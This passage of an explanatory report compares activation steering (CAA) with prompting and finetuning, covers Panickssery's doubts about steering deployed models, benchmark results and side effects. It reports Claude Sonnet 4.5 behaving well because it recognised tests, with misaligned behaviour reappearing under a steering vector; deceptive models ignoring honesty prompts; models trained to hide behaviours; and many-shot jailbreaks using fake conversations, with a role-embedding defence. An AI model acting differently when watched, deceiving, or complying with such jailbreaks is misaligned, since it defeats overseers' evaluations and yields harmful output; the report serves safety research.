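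After Google updated the model, the vector still raised accuracy from 75% to 92.6%, but the 256 examples now raised it to 95%, and LoRA did at least as well. Combining LoRA with the vector no longer helped. The vector had looked so good earlier partly because the older model was bad at learning from examples in its prompt. Turner wrote that this outcome fit Greenblatt's scepticism better than his own view. In the copy of the January 2024 post on Turner's website, the words "I was wrong!" now follow his hope that steering would work as well on frontier models.

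*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), the broadest comparison, gave a similar result. It tested ways of making Google's Gemma 2 models work a given concept into their answers. A language model gave each answer three grades from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three grades, so an answer graded 0 on any of them scores 0 overall. Prompting scored 0.894 on average, full finetuning 0.676 and LoRA 0.615. The method closest to CAA scored 0.239. That method subtracts the average activations for texts without the concept from those for texts with it.

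AxBench is only an indirect test of Panickssery's method. A typical concept is "terms related to apple trees", and making a model mention apple trees in an unrelated answer is quite different from making it less sycophantic. Prompting also has an advantage when the task is to mention a topic. But prompting beat steering by a large margin, and a language model wrote the prompts, so they didn't need the manual work raised as a concern in the CAA paper.

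Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, partly rebut AxBench's finding that steering works poorly with features from sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's activations down into many separate features. With a better way of choosing and labelling features, and a separately tuned strength for each, they came close to LoRA's score but remained behind prompting. They remark that the comparison with prompting can seem unfair, because developers train these models to follow instructions. That is a reasonable point about what the benchmark shows about a model's internals, but the same training is a good reason to use a prompt if the goal is just to change the model's behaviour.

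Better training also helps steering vectors. In *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained interventions on pairs of answers with and without the concept, and substantially narrowed the gap with prompting on Gemma models of 2 to 27 billion parameters. When the aim was to keep a concept out of the answers, their interventions also withstood attacks in the user's message that got around a written instruction, since a user's message can't remove a vector. However, their method amounts to finetuning a very small number of parameters, and it needs backward passes, so it loses much of CAA's advantage in compute.

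Larger models may be harder to steer without damage. *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* describes a small, informal test with vectors made from contrasting pairs about owls and hawks. The aim was to make models call a caracara, a kind of falcon, an owl. Smaller models gave the wrong answer while they could still solve simple coding problems, but larger ones became incoherent before they gave it. The test used only one question, so it is weak evidence, and models that resist being steered toward a false answer may not resist steering on traits such as sycophancy.

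*Do safety-relevant LLM steering vectors optimized on a single example generalize?* responds to the Gemini result by arguing that benchmarks like these miss the cases that matter most for safety, where prompting isn't enough. A deceptive model may ignore an instruction to be honest, while a steering vector changes its computation directly. This is a good argument against relying on prompts, but it doesn't show that steering would beat finetuning. CAA would have particular trouble with a deceptive model because it needs contrast pairs that bring out the deception, and developers may not know which inputs do that.

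## Why did she later question steering for deployed models?

Around 29 October 2025, nearly two years after the CAA paper, Panickssery wrote on LessWrong that papers about changing a model's behaviour by steering make her "slightly cringe at the naiveté of the idea". She found it odd to train a model for a task and then adjust its activations by hand. She asked why developers wouldn't train directly for the behaviour they want, using better data or a better reward function (the rule that scores a model's outputs during reinforcement learning).

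She called the approach "un-bitter-lesson-pilled", a reference to Richard Sutton's 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson". Sutton argued that general methods which benefit from more computing power have repeatedly beaten methods built on human insight into a problem. In chess, for example, programs that relied on massive search beat programs built around human understanding of the game. Steering depends on human judgement because someone has to choose the contrast pairs, the layer and the multiplier. Panickssery had written in an earlier comment that removing refusal completely is hard "unless you get the technique/vector right". Training leaves more of these decisions to an optimisation process that improves with more data and compute.

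The October comment also gives a reason to keep working on steering. A model learns a rich set of concepts during training, and a developer may want to use one of them to change its behaviour without knowing how to express it in a prompt or training examples. The "cleanest" change might then be to use the model's own representation of the concept. This argument fits Sutton's lesson better than it first seems to, because although a person chooses the concept, the representation comes from an enormous amount of training. But the method only works if the vector really captures the concept, and her own sycophancy vector also contained a preference for the letter A.

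### How much had she changed her mind?

One commenter replied that they had always thought steering was for safety and science rather than capabilities. Panickssery answered that she was talking about "controlling behavior in production", meaning steering the model that people use, whether to make it more truthful or change its writing style. She was not talking about steering used to look for flaws before release or test hypotheses about a model's internals.

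Her doubt therefore doesn't affect her 2023 argument for using steering in safety testing. It does apply to the CAA paper's proposal to use vectors on top of finetuning and system prompts, and to her own early attempts to make a chat model less sycophantic. She had clearly become less enthusiastic about using steering this way. But she described an instinctive reaction and argued against it in the next paragraph, so this was a doubt rather than a retraction. She cited no particular result that had changed her view.

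### Is a steering vector just a small LoRA?

Another commenter suggested that a steering vector is just "a weirdly-constructed LoRA with rank 1". If that's right, steering and training are more similar than she suggested in her comment.

Suppose part of a model multiplies its input x by a weight matrix W. LoRA leaves W alone and trains two thin matrices, A and B, whose product it adds to W:

(W + ABᵀ)x = Wx + A(Bᵀx)

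The rank of a LoRA is the number of columns in A and in B. With rank 1, A and B are single columns, a and b, and the LoRA adds a(b·x). Since b·x is a number, the LoRA always adds a multiple of a, and that multiple depends on the input. A steering vector adds the same αv for every input.

The commenter pointed out that language models usually have a few directions in which activations are very large and nearly constant. If one entry of x is always about 50, and b has 1/50 at that entry and zeros elsewhere, then b·x is always about 1. Setting a = αv then makes the LoRA add almost exactly the steering vector. The commenter put the variation at about 6% and called the result "*basically* equivalent but worse". Unlike CAA, this LoRA would also act on the user's prompt.

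Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026) worked out the relationship more generally in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*. Small changes to a layer's activations and to its weights have closely related effects, but each method can do things the other can't. In a simplified layer that outputs x + F(x), finetuning the weights that follow F changes the F(x) part and leaves x unchanged. Their form of steering acts on the sum, so it changes both parts together. Training the weights and the steering at the same time can adjust the two parts separately, and it beat either method alone by up to 3.8%.

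Their steering alone came within 0.2 to 0.9% of the accuracy of full finetuning, on average, while training only 0.04% as many parameters. But they trained these interventions on examples, and the size and direction of the change could depend on the input. The result is good evidence for intervening on activations, but it provides little evidence about vectors made by averaging contrast pairs. A developer could accept this result and still follow Panickssery's advice to train for the desired behaviour.

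Finetuning can also produce a steering vector. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, used LoRA to train Gemma 3 12B to choose consistently between risky and safe options, without telling it which was which. The vectors that the LoRA added to the activations nearly always lay along the same line, both on a training example and on an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. In cases like this, the main difference between steering and finetuning is how the vector is chosen.

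### Does averaging find the model's own concepts?

A third objection was that Panickssery's defence of steering might work for features from sparse autoencoders but not for contrast pairs. Her defence was about concepts that people don't know how to express in text. A sparse autoencoder can find a concept that nobody thought to look for, but to make contrast pairs, someone has to express the behaviour in text first.

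She answered "Perhaps", but thought CAA might still approximate the model's natural features better than training on the same prompts would, because it has "fewer degrees of freedom with the correct inductive bias". Finetuning can adjust many weights, so it has many ways to fit accidental patterns in the examples. CAA can only produce one direction, which is an advantage if the model represents the concept as a direction. In an earlier comment on a Google DeepMind research update, she had similarly expected that averaging over more pairs would cancel more of the spurious features. She said in October that she should check for new research, and she doesn't appear to have published an answer since.

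The evidence is mixed. Wang and colleagues found that a LoRA on one layer often generalised as well as LoRAs on every layer, or better, probably because it overfitted less. This fits her reasoning. They also trained steering vectors directly, which leaves even fewer numbers to adjust, but this didn't make the result easier to interpret. On the risk task, the words most closely associated with these vectors were less often about risk or safety than those for vectors extracted from the LoRA.

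In another of their tasks, the model had to learn that a codename such as "City 12345" stood for a real city. The obvious steering vector is the average activation for the city's name minus the activation for the codename. It worked well in early layers, but the trained vectors pointed in very different directions from it and differed between training runs. As with the role vectors that Kelkar and colleagues used to reduce sycophancy, it's hard to say which vector is the natural one.

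*Why Steering Works* (2026) offers some indirect support for her view. It fits curves describing how an intervention affects a model, then checks them on new data. The curves fit the new data more consistently for steering vectors than for LoRA, which suggests that the effects of vectors are more predictable, though a predictable effect can still come from the wrong concept.

A fairer test of the vector form itself would give both methods the same number of parameters. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026) does this for models that generate images and video. The researchers tried to reproduce the gains from reinforcement learning using either trained steering vectors or a LoRA of the same size. They detected no difference on three models. On the fourth, the vectors recovered 111.9% of the gain and the LoRA 69.7%. But the LoRA was better at teaching a model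 what particular people or objects look like. Vectors may be enough to bring out what a model can already do but less suited to teaching it something new.

Results in language models are similarly uneven. In *Trained steering vectors may work as activation oracles*, steering vectors with about 295,000 trained parameters nearly matched a LoRA with about 175 million on one test of reading information from activations, but did worse than it on another.

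These vectors mostly came from training, while her claim was about vectors computed by averaging. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) compares contrastive vectors with three other kinds, using them to make models acknowledge cues that influenced their answers. All four kinds had similar effects. None of these studies settles her question, which would require comparing CAA with finetuning on the same pairs to see which one changes the intended concept without affecting anything else.

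### Side effects in other behaviours

A developer who steers a deployed model has to worry about the vector's side effects. In *STEERINGSAFETY*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) tested CAA and four other steering methods on three open models with 2 to 8 billion weights. They steered the models to hallucinate less, to be less biased or to comply with harmful requests, then used 17 datasets to measure the effects on these and other behaviours.

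Steering against hallucination made Gemma 2 2B's political opinions more left-leaning and Llama 3.1 8B's more right-leaning. CAA improved Llama's accuracy on factual questions by 50% relative to its baseline, but made it worse at sticking to information in the prompt. Social behaviours such as sycophancy were especially vulnerable to side effects. Reasoning scores barely changed, so a developer who checked only a test like MMLU would miss most of these effects.

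Siu and colleagues also divided each method's improvement on its target by the typical size of its side effects. These are CAA's ratios for the two goals a developer would actually have:

| Goal | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less hallucination | 0.04 | 0.77 | 0.23 |
| Less bias | −0.41 | 4.14 | −0.05 |

A ratio below 1 means the side effects were larger than the improvement, and a negative ratio means the target behaviour got worse. CAA did well in only one of the six cases. Some other methods did much better on bias, but none was reliably good at reducing hallucination across the three models.

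Steering only on prompts that seem to need it usually gave a better trade-off, but using this method against one type of hallucination still made Llama more biased and more likely to comply with harmful requests.

These results support Panickssery's unease about using steering in production, but they don't show that training is better, because Siu and colleagues didn't test finetuned models the same way. They cite earlier work in which finetuning also damaged safety behaviours it wasn't meant to affect.

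### When training goes wrong

The commenter who had asked about safety gave another answer to Panickssery's question. Developers can't always train directly for the behaviour they want, because a model may learn a different goal from the one they meant to reward. Steering doesn't fully avoid this problem, since contrast pairs can be ambiguous too. But a vector can still be a useful second safeguard if it fails in different ways from training.

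Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, provide the best evidence for this use. They made an honesty vector from 50 scenarios in which the model had made a mistake, such as missing a security flaw in some code, and the affected user asked about it. The vector pointed in nearly the same direction as a CAA vector would have. They compared adding it at every token with two methods that change only the tokens that look dishonest. One of these selective methods uses the rule

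h' = h + (s − ρ)v̂ if ρ < m, and h' = h otherwise

Here v̂ is the honesty direction scaled to length 1, and ρ measures how far the token's activation h points along it. The boundary m separates dishonest from honest activations, and s is a value typical of honest answers. If m is 0 and s is 2, a token at −1 moves to 2, while a token at 1.5 doesn't move. The other method reflects the token across the boundary, so at full strength a token at −1 moves to 1.

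When a system prompt told Llama 3.3 70B to be deceptive, all three methods restored much of its honesty and kept its answers fluent. Adding the vector everywhere lowered the model's scores on three tests of general ability and made it repeat itself more in long conversations. The reflection method preserved those abilities best, but the rule above damaged them when used for honesty on Llama, because many ordinary tokens fell near or below the boundary and were steered unnecessarily.

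They also tested a model that finetuning on risky financial data had made less honest. Its score on MASK, an honesty benchmark, had fallen from 56.3% to 46.2%. Without any retraining, a vector made beforehand from the original model raised the score to 79.4% with one selective method and 74.6% with the other.

This is a real answer to "why not just train?", although Herbster and colleagues didn't test whether a little more finetuning would have fixed the model equally well. Their coherence score also covers only fluency, structure and grammar. They acknowledge the side effects that Siu and colleagues found but didn't check for shifts in, say, political opinions.

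### What laboratories have used it for

The clearest example of steering at a major laboratory comes from safety testing, a use Panickssery had exempted from her doubts. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes how Anthropic audited Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour on existing tests had dropped to 0%, but this was because it had got better at recognising tests and behaving well in them. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a vector for evaluation awareness, the rate rose to about 8%. The vector came from a single contrastive pair of prompts, and features from sparse autoencoders did no better.

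This case fits her defence of steering well. It's hard to write test scenarios so realistic that a capable model never detects the test, but researchers can intervene on the model's own representation of being tested. Side effects also matter less when nobody will use the steered model, though they still matter for interpreting the result, because the vector itself could cause some of the bad behaviour. Google DeepMind's interpretability team calls ruling this out a core difficulty.

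Herbster and colleagues found steering useful for audits too. They gave an investigating AI agent their honesty vector and asked it to uncover behaviours that other researchers had trained models to hide. The agent succeeded about 80 to 90% of the time, compared with about 40% when it used an earlier honesty-steering tool on the same models.

The DeepMind team's view on changing behaviour more generally is close to Panickssery's. They write that finetuning or better data is often sufficient, as finetuning was for Gemini 1.5, and recommend steering where it complements those methods.

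### Filtering data and marking who wrote what

In 2025, Panickssery also co-wrote work on two other ways to make models safer. Both are examples of acting earlier in a model's development, but she didn't present either as a replacement for steering, so they aren't evidence of what she thinks of it.

The first removes dangerous material before a model can learn from it. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025), Chen, Tucker and nine colleagues, including Panickssery, used a classifier to find documents with harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, then trained models from scratch with and without those documents. Filtering reduced accuracy on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so filtering removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing. Scores on harmless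 tasks didn't fall significantly.

A steering vector might stop a model from giving a dangerous answer, but the knowledge would still be in its weights. Filtering the training data can keep some of that knowledge out, but it requires training a new model. Chen and colleagues hadn't yet tested how easily someone could restore the knowledge by finetuning. Removing knowledge is also a different task from making a model honest or less sycophantic, which is what CAA was for.

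The second approach is closer to steering. Cem Anil originally proposed it, and Panickssery and Christopher Ackerman describe it in *Role embeddings*. Chat models use special markers to separate the user's messages from the assistant's, but an attacker can write a fake conversation inside a user message. If the fake assistant complies with enough harmful requests, the real one tends to comply too. This attack is called a many-shot jailbreak. Schneier on Security's *Interesting Paper Exploring Prompt Injection* (2026) reports later research that supports this diagnosis. It found that models recognise roles by the style of the text as well as by the markers.

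Panickssery and Ackerman added one fixed vector to every user token and another to every assistant token, so that a model could always distinguish the two. They finetuned Llama 3 on about 2,000 examples with the vectors in place. Each extra fake exchange in an attack then increased the chance of a harmful answer by less than it did after the same finetuning without the vectors. Adding the vectors without finetuning also weakened the effect of extra exchanges, but made good answers to the attacks less likely.

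They distinguish this from activation steering, which picks a direction that already means something to the model. The role vectors are a small fixed set whose meaning the model learns during training. The finetuned model got worse at continuing number sequences, a harmless task that also depends on learning from examples in the prompt. They thought this might be because they had added the vectors so late, and for a production model they proposed using them from the start of instruction finetuning.
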